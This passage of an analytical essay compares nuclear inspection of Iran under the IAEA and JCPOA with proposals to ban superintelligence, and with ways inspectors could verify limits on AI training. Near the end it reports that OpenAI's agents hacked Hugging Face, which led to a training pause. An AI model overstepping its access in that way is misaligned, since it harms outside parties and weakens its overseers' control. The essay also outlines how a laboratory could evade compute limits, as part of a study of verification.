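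This plant matters despite its small size, because enriching uranium from 60% to 90% takes so little work that a fairly small number of centrifuges could do it, if they survived and Iran could run them undetected. Much of the stock is probably close by. The Agency believes that more than 200 kg of it remains at one site, Murphy reports. Grossi said in June 2026 that there was a "widespread impression" that it was still near the Isfahan plant, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. In February 2026 the Agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnel entrances. Iran could have been moving the uranium, clearing rubble or guarding the site.

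The strikes of June 2025 lasted twelve days, and at the end of the month the Agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran never implemented them, and it declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution demanding information about the stock. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and the Agency stopped its remaining verification work.

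Khamenei died in the first strikes of that war, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. The best-known American judgement about Iran's intentions was about him. Whether or not it was accurate in March 2025, it is poor evidence of what his successors want. They have more reason than he had to think that only a bomb would protect them, but they also have fewer means of making one and a stronger fear of detection. In October 2026 Grossi reported no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged plants.

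Trump declared the June memorandum dead on 8 July. On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, which it had last done in 2006. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The United States, Britain, France and Germany, which proposed the resolution, argued in a joint statement, published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that the Board had no choice, because the Agency's statute obliges it to report non-compliance once it has found it. The Board had put off reporting Iran since June 2025 to give it time, but Iran's cooperation had got worse.

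The referral therefore completes the finding of June 2025, which concerned uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. It is not a new verdict on the 60% stock or the bombed sites. Western officials suspect the traces are further evidence of a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, according to Newsday. So in 2026 the Board formally reported Iran for not explaining events from more than twenty years earlier, while most governments were far more worried about uranium that inspectors had last measured in June 2025. Murphy expects little from the Council, where Russia and China have vetoes.

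The Agency addressed the more recent problem in its report of 13 November 2026, stating that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared nuclear material, as quoted by The Times of Israel. Tabnak's introduction to the text correctly stresses that this does not prove that Iran has diverted anything, since the statement concerns what inspectors know. But their lack of knowledge matters most for the 60% stock, and Grossi told the Board on 18 November that the Agency had lost track of it almost 18 months earlier.

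### Iran's case for refusing access

Iran mainly argues that inspections would help its enemies bomb it. Reza Najafi, its ambassador in Vienna, told the Board in November that the United States was still threatening its nuclear sites and was reportedly offering rewards for information about its scientists and facilities. Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* reports that he questioned whether attackers could use what inspectors learned, and said Iran would judge each request separately. In September, Iran called normal inspections under attack "irrational" and "materially impracticable", according to Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026).

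Iran also argues that the Agency is blaming the wrong party. Inspectors were measuring the stock until the day Israel attacked, and lost track of it because of the bombing. Najafi contrasted the Board's silence with the international condemnation that followed Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Grossi has said armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter and the Agency's statute, but Iran wants an explicit condemnation of these strikes.

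The four Western governments replied, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that no technical or nuclear safety reason now keeps inspectors out, and that no state may suspend its safeguards obligations under any circumstances. The first reply doesn't address Iran's main worry, since Iran fears another air raid more than radiation or falling masonry. The legal reply is stronger, because Najafi claims that Iran has a right to suspend its obligations but says that it has not yet done so. If Iran has not suspended them, they still apply, and it is breaching them in practice.

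To rule out diversion, the Agency needs to know where the uranium is and how much is left, but an air force would need the same information to destroy it. Keeping the locations secret protects the stock from bombing and would also hide a diversion from inspectors. Iran's refusal is therefore weak evidence of what it intends, because a government that only feared airstrikes would behave in much the same way as one hiding a weapons programme. Iran did let inspectors carry out their usual work at Bushehr in September and October 2026, but the fuel there was never the concern.

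Grossi has sought a compromise. He told the Security Council on 27 October that a revised version of the Cairo agreement could help, and that the Agency was ready to consider Iran's legitimate safety and security concerns. The November report encourages Iran to take "incremental steps", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. But Iran's conditions have little to do with inspection procedures. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in mid-November that inspectors could not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's demands had been met. On 29 November the head of its atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, repeated that the Agency could not demand inspections while unwilling to condemn the attacks, according to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*. He said that keeping inspectors out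 was a wartime security measure and had nothing to do with secrecy.

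## Banning a purpose or banning an activity

The NPT forbids nuclear explosives, and Foster's test left governments to infer whether earlier work was meant to produce them. This is a purpose rule, because an accuser has to show what the accused was trying to achieve. An activity rule forbids an act whatever the reason for it. The 2015 deal between six powers and Iran relied mainly on activity rules.

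### The limits on enrichment

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) reprints the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). In it Iran repeated that it would never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", which is a purpose rule like the NPT's. Most of the other nuclear commitments were narrower and easier to check. Iran agreed to:

- install no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its basic type for enrichment at Natanz, for ten years;
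- enrich uranium only at Natanz and only to 3.67%, for 15 years;
- hold no more than 300 kg of that uranium, measured as the gas that centrifuges spin, for 15 years;
- extract no plutonium from spent reactor fuel, for 15 years.

Inspectors could check these limits by counting, weighing and measuring. Governments still disagree about why Iran enriched uranium to 60%, but inspectors could tell that this exceeded the 3.67% limit without knowing the reason.

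Proving a breach was easier than deciding what should follow from it. The deal's text records Iran's warning that it would treat new nuclear sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, so Iran could present its later breaches as a response. This makes the breaches weaker evidence of a weapons purpose than they would have been if the United States had kept to the deal.

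The limits also ruled out much lawful work, since the NPT sets no maximum for enrichment under safeguards. A large power reactor uses more than 20 tonnes of uranium fuel a year, so a stock of 300 kg could not have supported a national fuel industry. The deal partly compensated for this by giving Iran access to fuel it had not made itself. Finished fuel from Russia did not count towards the 300 kg, and Iran could buy extra fuel for its research reactor in Tehran at market prices. The resolution says that the deal sets no precedent for other states.

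### Section T

The enrichment limits concern bomb material. Section T, a single paragraph in the deal's first annex, deals with the weapon itself. It bars Iran from four activities:

- using computer models to simulate a nuclear explosive device;
- working on systems that detonate an explosive at many points, if they are suitable for a nuclear device;
- working on the fast cameras and X-ray equipment that record explosions, if they are suitable for developing such a device;
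- working on neutron sources driven by explosives, or on special materials for them.

The ban covers designing, developing and acquiring these things as well as using them, and it has no end date.

Iran could get permission for the detonation systems and the recording equipment, because both have ordinary uses. It had to apply to the Joint Commission, made up of Iran, the six powers and the European Union, which could approve the work for non-nuclear purposes, subject to monitoring. There was no such exception for simulations of a nuclear device or for neutron sources driven by explosives.

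Most of this matches what Iran and the Agency had just spent years arguing about. Under Section T, Iran would have had to explain its conventional reason for using a high-speed camera or a multipoint detonation system, then wait for approval before using it. If Iran had gone ahead without permission and the equipment was suitable for a bomb, it would have been in breach even if its purpose really was conventional.

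The 2017 Brookings commentary *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* explains why banning an activity helps an accuser. Its author, who had confronted foreign governments over Iranian nuclear activities, found it "an incredibly useful distinction" that officials would need to show only that the work was going on, not what Iran intended. Protecting the source of the information could still make that difficult.

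The commentary somewhat overstates the gain. Experts can disagree about whether a camera is "suitable" for developing a bomb. The rule on computer models is even harder to apply, because running a program that calculates shock waves breaks it only if the program is used to simulate a nuclear device. The Institute for Science and International Security, which alleges that Iran probably broke this rule after 2016, acknowledges that cover stories for such modelling are often hard to see through. An inspector still has to work out what a calculation represents, but that is a much narrower question than what a government wants.

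#### What approval costs, and what it adds

Section T affected people with no interest in nuclear weapons. *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (Blanc, 2017) points out that oil-exploration laboratories also use multipoint detonation systems. An Iranian munitions designer who wanted one would have had to explain the project to a commission that included the United States, and accept monitoring. Most armed forces would find this very unwelcome.

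An approval procedure can make unapproved work much better evidence of guilt, but only if innocent users are willing to apply. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of states with a weapons programme and 10% of other states with an arms industry work secretly on multipoint detonation. Discovering such work would raise the suspected probability of a weapons programme from 10% to about 18%. If an approval procedure existed and only 1% of the innocent states still worked in secret, the same discovery would raise it to about 69%. If applying meant showing a munition to an adversary, perhaps 5% would still work in secret, and the discovery would raise it to only about 31%. A procedure that burdens applicants therefore also weakens inspectors' evidence.

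### Whether Section T could be verified

Section T does not mention the Agency or explain how anyone should check compliance. Yukiya Amano, then the director general, told Reuters in September 2017 that "our tools are limited". He said Iran had promised declarations or access in other parts of the deal, but he saw no such commitment in Section T. According to VietNamNet, which carried the interview, he hoped the Joint Commission would discuss the problem and thought even a clearer definition of the technology would help.

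Russia held that the Agency had no authority over Section T (Murphy, *IAEA Chief Calls for Clarity on Disputed Section of Iran Nuclear Deal*, 2017). The Western powers and the Agency disagreed. Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the United Nations, responded that the parties "must have a common understanding of its terms" (reprinted in Iran Watch, *Ambassador Haley on IAEA Inspections*, 2017). This was partly the old dispute over the Agency's mandate. The Security Council had asked the director general to verify Iran's "nuclear-related commitments" under the deal, and Section T is among them, which is a strong argument against Russia's position.

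Blanc, then at the Carnegie Endowment, thought the alarm was misplaced. He reported that the Agency expected to do 90 to 95% of the work with its powers under the Additional Protocol, and that none of the remaining ambiguous situations had yet come up. If one did, the Agency could use the deal's own access procedure. It would first give Iran its reasons and ask for an explanation. If it then requested access and the two sides could not agree within 14 days, the Joint Commission had up to seven days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by five of its eight votes. Iran then had three days to comply.

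The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union had five votes between them, so Iran, Russia and China could not have blocked a request that the other five supported. Once the United States had left, the remaining four were one vote short. Even when the procedure worked, it could take 24 days. Uranium particles may well remain after 24 days of cleaning, but someone can drive a camera away, and a technician can wipe a computer in an afternoon. The procedure therefore suited the enrichment rules better than Section T.

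According to Blanc, senior Agency staff also wanted Iran to declare its past work and the equipment that Section T now covered, so that inspectors had a baseline. Blanc doubted the value of this because Iran would almost certainly have given an incomplete and misleading answer. But inspectors can use a false declaration by comparing it with what they find later, as they did with Iran's uranium metal.

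The other request was for detailed technical specifications of the equipment that would cause concern. Blanc's objection to this request is stronger. A list of exact limits might "essentially license" Iran to use equipment just below them, and it might discourage the Agency from investigating something that looked suspicious for other reasons. He preferred to judge each case separately, which makes evasion harder but brings back the arguments about suitability that a list would have avoided.

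### What the proposals on superintelligence forbid

People who want to ban superintelligence face the same choice between banning a purpose and banning an activity. They have also tried a third approach, a capability rule, which forbids systems that can do certain things, whatever their makers intended and however they built them.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety described it in a newsletter.

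A short paragraph of context describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This describes a capability, but the ban applies to "development", a term about as vague as "manufacture" in the NPT. If development means producing such a system, an inspector would have to wait until the system existed. If it means trying to build one, the inspector would have to prove a purpose. That would be easy at first because, as the same paragraph notes, many leading AI companies openly state that superintelligence is their goal, but a ban would give them good reason to stop saying so.

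The conditions for lifting the ban are also open to interpretation. The limits in the Iran deal had fixed end dates, but the statement's ban would last until scientists and the public had changed their minds, and the statement does not specify who would decide when that has happened. In the nuclear system, the Agency makes a comparable decision about when it can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. But the statement is an appeal, not a draft law, so its signatories could reasonably leave such details to legislators.

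#### The bill of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, defines the term by capability. A system counts if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

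Matching people across a broad range of tasks is a much lower standard than outperforming everyone at nearly everything. A prosecutor could argue that some AI systems already on sale meet the lower standard. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a higher one by describing an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". A system that equals people at many tasks but surpasses them at few would meet the lower standard but not the press release's.

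The bill combines this permanent ban with a pause on developing advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. The pause is more like a ban on an activity, although its reach would depend on how the law defined "advanced". The sponsors also want an immediate halt to certain capabilities, such as AI developing new AI in place of humans.

Under the summary, a person who "attempts to violate or circumvent" these prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Criminal courts usually require proof of intent to convict someone of an attempt, so purpose would matter again in the cases with the heaviest penalties.

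The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that, the day before the bill was introduced, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI".

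#### A draft treaty with numbers in it

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that argues for halting progress towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty that would put the United States and China in charge. Scher and colleagues modelled parts of the treaty on the NPT and call its figures best guesses.

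The first article of the draft includes a purpose rule, since it forbids states not only to develop superintelligence but to "seek" to develop it. The draft's definition of superintelligence is a capability rule, covering any AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But inspectors would spend most of their time checking compliance with activity rules about training, in which a computer adjusts an AI system's internal numbers until it performs well.

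The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. It divides new training runs into three groups:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with advance notice, approved methods and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

The cap on further training of an existing system would be lower, at 10²³ FLOP. For runs in the middle group, the developer would hand over its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector on site would both have to approve the run in writing. A technical body could allow exceptions to the limits for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, much as the Joint Commission could allow detonation systems for non-nuclear work.

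To prevent secret training, the draft also requires owners to keep every large group of AI chips at a declared site. The largest group allowed elsewhere is the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia chips), which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A secret cluster that small could still break the rules, but only slowly. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

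One clause in the draft treaty ties the activity rules to purpose by stating that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim" of creating superintelligence. This reverses the presumption of peaceful use that Henri Eschauzier wanted in 1968. The accuser does not have to prove intent, but the clause gives the accused no way to rebut the assumption. A laboratory that exceeded the limits because it miscounted its operations would legally be trying to build superintelligence. It could face penalties that begin with diplomacy and sanctions but could extend to physical disruption.

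The draft treaty's weakest enforcement provision is its rule for challenge inspections of suspected hidden sites. The Executive Council must approve these inspections unanimously. The council would at first consist only of the two leading members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Iran had no comparable veto in the Joint Commission. The United States and China would still gather their own intelligence on each other, and inspectors would remain at declared sites.

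### What an inspector would have to prove

The same proposal often contains more than one kind of rule, and each requires different evidence:

| Prohibition | Kind of rule | What an inspector would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| NPT, work short of an explosive | Purpose | The work was meant for a nuclear explosive |
| Iran deal, enrichment limits | Activity | A number was above its limit |
| Iran deal, Section T | Activity, mostly | The work happened without any required approval, and the tools suited a bomb |
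| Statement of 2025 | Capability or purpose, depending on "development" | A system outperforms all humans, or its makers were trying to build one that would |
| US bill, permanent ban | Capability | A system matches people across many tasks, or could disempower humanity |
| Draft treaty, training limits | Activity | A run used too many operations |
| Draft treaty, research restrictions | Activity, defined by its effect | The research would materially advance AI towards superintelligence |

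Capability rules are the most direct because they forbid only what people fear. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict before training what a new AI will be able to do. Testing the finished system is too late if it is already dangerous.

Activity rules let an inspector act earlier, without having to establish intent. They also cover accidents, which matter more for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nobody builds a working bomb by mistake, so the NPT loses little by basing its ban on purpose. But a company might train a larger model to get a better product and end up with a superintelligence it never planned. Scher and colleagues raise this problem in discussing the international protocol on blinding lasers, which bans the use of weapons "specifically designed" to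 cause permanent blindness. They consider this wording too weak for their treaty because it would not stop somebody from making the banned thing unintentionally. If they are right that accidental superintelligence is possible, even perfect knowledge of a developer's intentions would not be enough to enforce a ban.

Definite numerical limits also leave less to argue about. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. The two countries had a physical reason to expect that a larger number meant a larger explosion, but the relation between the size of a training run and the danger of the resulting AI is much less certain.

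#### Harmless work above the limit

According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 AI models had used more than 10²⁴ operations in training by mid-2025. The draft would have forbidden all of them, though none was a superintelligence. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, used about three times the limit.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below existing models, because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and a limit that is too high could be disastrous. People who share their view that superintelligence could kill everyone will accept many needless prohibitions to prevent it, but those who consider this very unlikely will mostly see the lost medicines, products and research. The enrichment limits on Iran involved a similar trade-off, but they restricted one country that the Security Council had already sanctioned, while the limits on AI would apply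 to every developer worldwide.

#### Dangerous work below the limit

Limits on computation also become outdated. Scher and colleagues report that better methods have cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, after one year a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had previously taken 3 × 10²⁴, roughly the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3. After a little more than four years, the gain would be a hundredfold. A run of 10²² operations, at the limit of what the draft treaty leaves unrestricted, would then produce a system about as capable as a run at the forbidden level did when the treaty began.

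The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limits immediately for 30 days if waiting posed a security risk. Keeping them lower after that would require the Executive Council's approval. But lowering them a hundredfold to keep pace would put the monitoring threshold at 10²⁰ operations, which a single H100 can perform in little more than a day. Scher and colleagues concede that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable.

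The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. States could not fund, teach or publish research that the treaty's technical body prohibited. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would still be allowed if it did not advance general cognitive capabilities.

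These restrictions are activity rules, but applying them requires judgements that counting operations does not. An inspector would have to decide whether an idea "would materially advance" AI towards superintelligence, often before anyone had tried it on a large scale. A technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train might do the same for a general one. The draft also restricts training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the limits on computation, so whether a method is covered depends on what the researcher intended.

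Scher and colleagues propose that officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a group small enough to monitor. But millions of other people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Monitoring even a small share of them would intrude considerably on ordinary scientific life, and most of those monitored would have done nothing wrong.

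The draft's limits also apply to training, but not to everything a finished system might do. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing AIs could contribute much to creating superintelligence. A year later, Sanders and Casar claimed in a press release that AI models could automate research to build smarter AI. If so, a developer could make forbidden progress with an old model, without a large training run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how hard it would be for inspectors to monitor such use.

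The limits would be least useful against a new kind of AI that needs little computation. Scher and colleagues write that such a project might involve only a few researchers using commonly available hardware. It would stay below every threshold and might use methods that nobody had thought to restrict. The ban on seeking superintelligence would still apply, but an accuser would have to show what the researchers were trying to build.

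## What the nuclear methods could show about an AI laboratory

A ban on seeking superintelligence would require inspectors to judge what a laboratory meant to build, much as Foster's test left governments to judge intent in 1968. If inspectors suspected an AI laboratory of breaking the ban, they could look at who does the work, what the laboratory buys and studies, how it behaves under inspection and what its papers contain, as the Agency did in Iran. They would learn less from any sign that many ordinary AI companies also show.

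### Teams, chips and electricity

A company seeking superintelligence might put its best researchers into a closed team with its own computers. But companies also close off teams to protect unreleased products, so while the work is legal, a closed team is poor evidence that a company is seeking superintelligence. A ban would remove many of the teams closed for innocent reasons. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on the most advanced AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

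Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of laboratories with the forbidden aim have a secret team, and that a ban cuts the share of other laboratories that have one from 25% to 5%. If the chance that a laboratory has the forbidden aim starts at 10%, discovering a secret team would raise it to about 15% before the ban and about 47% after it.

Few people can advance the most capable systems, so investigators could also look at where those people go to work. Iraq shows how this evidence can mislead. Many of its former nuclear staff still held government jobs in 2002, which contributed to the mistaken belief that the programme had restarted. After a ban, thousands of AI researchers would need new jobs, and many would move together simply because they like working together.

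The link between the AMAD Plan's uranium project and its missile study was the most telling sign of the plan's purpose. Projects at AI companies are linked too. Researchers find a better training method, engineers use it to train a larger model, and the model then helps the researchers. But a company that only wants a better product has the same links, so they don't rule out an innocent purpose.

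An inspector can infer even less from purchases. Building superintelligence would probably take huge numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and expensive staff, but so does running any large AI business. Suppose 80% of developers seeking superintelligence build a giant computing cluster, and so do 70% of other large developers. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 70, or 1.14, so building a cluster raises a 50% suspicion only to 53%. With these invented figures, not building a cluster is slightly more informative, because it lowers the same suspicion to 40%.

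Ten signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.14, would together raise a 50% suspicion to about 79% if they were independent. But they wouldn't be independent, because a company that buys the chips also needs the power supply and the engineers to run them, so an inspector who has already seen the cluster would learn almost nothing from the electricity bill.

Disguised purchases look more suspicious, but a buyer who can't buy openly has to disguise the purchase whatever it is for, as Iraq did with its aluminium tubes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide where they were going. US export controls barred the buyers from getting these chips openly, so the deception doesn't show what they wanted them for. If a treaty required owners to register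 their chips, an unregistered purchase would be a breach whatever its purpose.

### Research that builds better AI

Inspectors in Iran gave most weight to work that has almost no use except in a bomb, such as calculating the yield of a compressed uranium core. The nearest candidate for such work in AI is automated AI research, the use of AI systems to improve AI. Its end point is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

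OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has set dates for such work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and had met a smaller goal by September 2026. This was a "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI published measurements of how its researchers used agents, meaning AI programs that carry out a task over many steps:

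- By mid-August 2026 the agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June they had done less than the humans.
- The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI output a day at the prices customers pay.
- High-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote.
- People had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

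Anthropic published its own figures the same month, using a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" refers to AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic compiled the figure from internal work records, including staff messages, and found no work at AL5.

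Automated research has at least two uses besides building superintelligence, so neither company would fail an inspector's test for innocence for lack of another use. OpenAI says an automated researcher could also work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and on defences against dangerous AI, and that automation could lower the cost of advanced AI for everyone. The agents are also products. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 4.5% of all public code changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

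An inspector can compare the scale of the work with the reason given for it, as the Carnegie framework would. Mint reports that in one week of July 2026 Anthropic devoted about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development to safety. In the part of that work driven by AI, the share was about 12%, which left about seven-eighths of the computing power there for other purposes. Computing power is an imperfect measure, as Anthropic cautioned. Raj's *AI is now building AI* gives the company's explanation that safety research can take a lot of time without using as much computing power as training a leading model. Even allowing for this, safety probably doesn't explain most of the automated research, while commercial reasons easily could.

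A commercial reason is much weaker evidence of innocence in AI than in nuclear work. A power company gains nothing by making its fuel more like bomb material, so an enrichment plant run for profit has no reason to go beyond reactor fuel. An AI company can sell each improvement, and superintelligence might be the most valuable product of all. Somebody who builds better AI purely for money may therefore be building superintelligence too, and an inspector may be unable to separate the commercial work from the prohibited work.

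It is also hard to tell from such measurements how far the work has got. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, describes Anthropic's published measurements as ways to communicate the pace of AI development, which is different from its purpose. Even pace is hard to establish. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, points out that eight times the code does not mean eight times the research, since coding is only part of the job. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, his models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. He adds that some colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

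### What inspectors could see in a data centre

Uranium particles survived at Varamin for 16 years after Iran demolished most of the site's buildings. A training run leaves no such particles, but the computers it runs on are large and expensive, and they can keep records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could use these computers to check for forbidden training. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. The owner would keep a register of what the chips did, and the inspectors would re-run a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trusted. If the register accounted for enough of the chips' time, too little would remain for a forbidden training run.

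Accounting for chip-hours is similar to how the Agency accounts for uranium, and small gaps are a problem in both. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the most the American draft treaty would allow, needs about 280,000 chip-hours at full speed, or 4% of the total. The Agency once accepted a gap of 7% in Iran's uranium-metal accounts as measurement error. The same tolerance here would hide nearly two runs of that size. Real training doesn't reach full speed, so it would use more chip-hours and be somewhat easier to notice, but a lab that was cheating could spread the run over several months to make it harder to detect.

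Inspectors could also try to tell from outside what the chips are doing. Training a model, for example, uses a lot of power, and in different patterns from running a finished one. Scher and Thiergart think that measuring power alone would probably not catch a government trying to deceive inspectors. They prefer limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have very fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text that users send and receive, but not the far larger amount of data that chips exchange when many groups train one model together. This limit would make the forbidden training impractical, so inspectors wouldn't have to recognise it.

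None of this would catch small-scale research. Scher cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need a bigger test. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on declared clusters for undeclared methods. A secret project could not then use its discoveries on the largest computers.

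Research records could reveal more about a laboratory's purpose than its machines do. Researchers write down ideas and results for later use, and Scher notes that this often leaves a paper trail that a search warrant could uncover. He also suggests that laboratories register research plans before starting. If inspectors then found forbidden work, either they had wrongly approved it or the laboratory had evaded registration, and the laboratory would find it much harder to claim an honest mistake.

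Inspectors could also learn from how a laboratory responds to limits, although the response is easy to misread. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that the computing power allotted to models of Astra's class fell by 59% in the following week, while the amount for other models rose by 17%, making up about 85% of the difference. An inspector would have thought the company had slowed down after seeing only the drop, or might have suspected evasion after seeing only the rise. OpenAI attributes the shift to researchers finding other uses for valuable computing power. That is plausible, and it means a limit on one kind of work will tend to push resources into whatever the limit doesn't cover.

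### Refusing to show the code

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors could presume a violation when somebody refuses to cooperate, as it says happens in nuclear non-proliferation. An agreement could also make refusal itself a breach, much as the IAEA Board treated Iran's lack of cooperation in June 2025.

A refusal is much weaker evidence of a forbidden aim, because honest laboratories also have reason to refuse. A company's code, data and model weights (the numbers that training produces, which make up the finished system) may be worth billions of dollars, and anyone who copies the weights has the whole product. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of laboratories with something to hide would refuse to show inspectors their code, and so would 80% of honest ones. A refusal would then raise the probability that a laboratory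 has something to hide from 10% to only about 11%.

The figures change if inspectors can check compliance without seeing secrets. Baker and colleagues propose that trusted devices analyse the data and report only whether the work complied. If laboratories were offered such checks, perhaps 70% of guilty ones would still refuse but only 10% of honest ones, and a refusal would raise the estimated probability of guilt from 10% to about 44%. Protecting trade secrets therefore helps inspectors as well as companies, because it gives honest laboratories less reason to refuse.

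However, many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been thoroughly tested. Governments might also distrust them, since a device that can read all the traffic between a rival's chips could be used for spying. Until an independent test ruled that out, a laboratory could reasonably say that it objected to the device and not to being inspected.

### Aims that developers declare

Iran has always denied wanting a bomb, and the Agency spent much of its effort on documents that might contradict that denial. Many leading AI companies openly state that superintelligence is their goal, and Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* names Anthropic as one of several focusing on recursive self-improvement. An inspector can learn this from public sources, without a stolen archive.

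It's less clear what such a statement commits a company to. *Research acceleration* sets a dated goal of building an automated researcher that works under human supervision. It also states that whether and how to proceed to full self-improvement must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". OpenAI adds that it doesn't yet know how to get there safely, and promises to slow or stop if it finds that it cannot sufficiently safeguard a system.

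Outsiders can check the goal when the date arrives. The promise has already had some effect. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause lasted two weeks, and other research resumed under tighter controls or had never stopped. But OpenAI decided for itself when the risk was unacceptable and when it was acceptable again, so the promise gives outsiders nothing definite to enforce.

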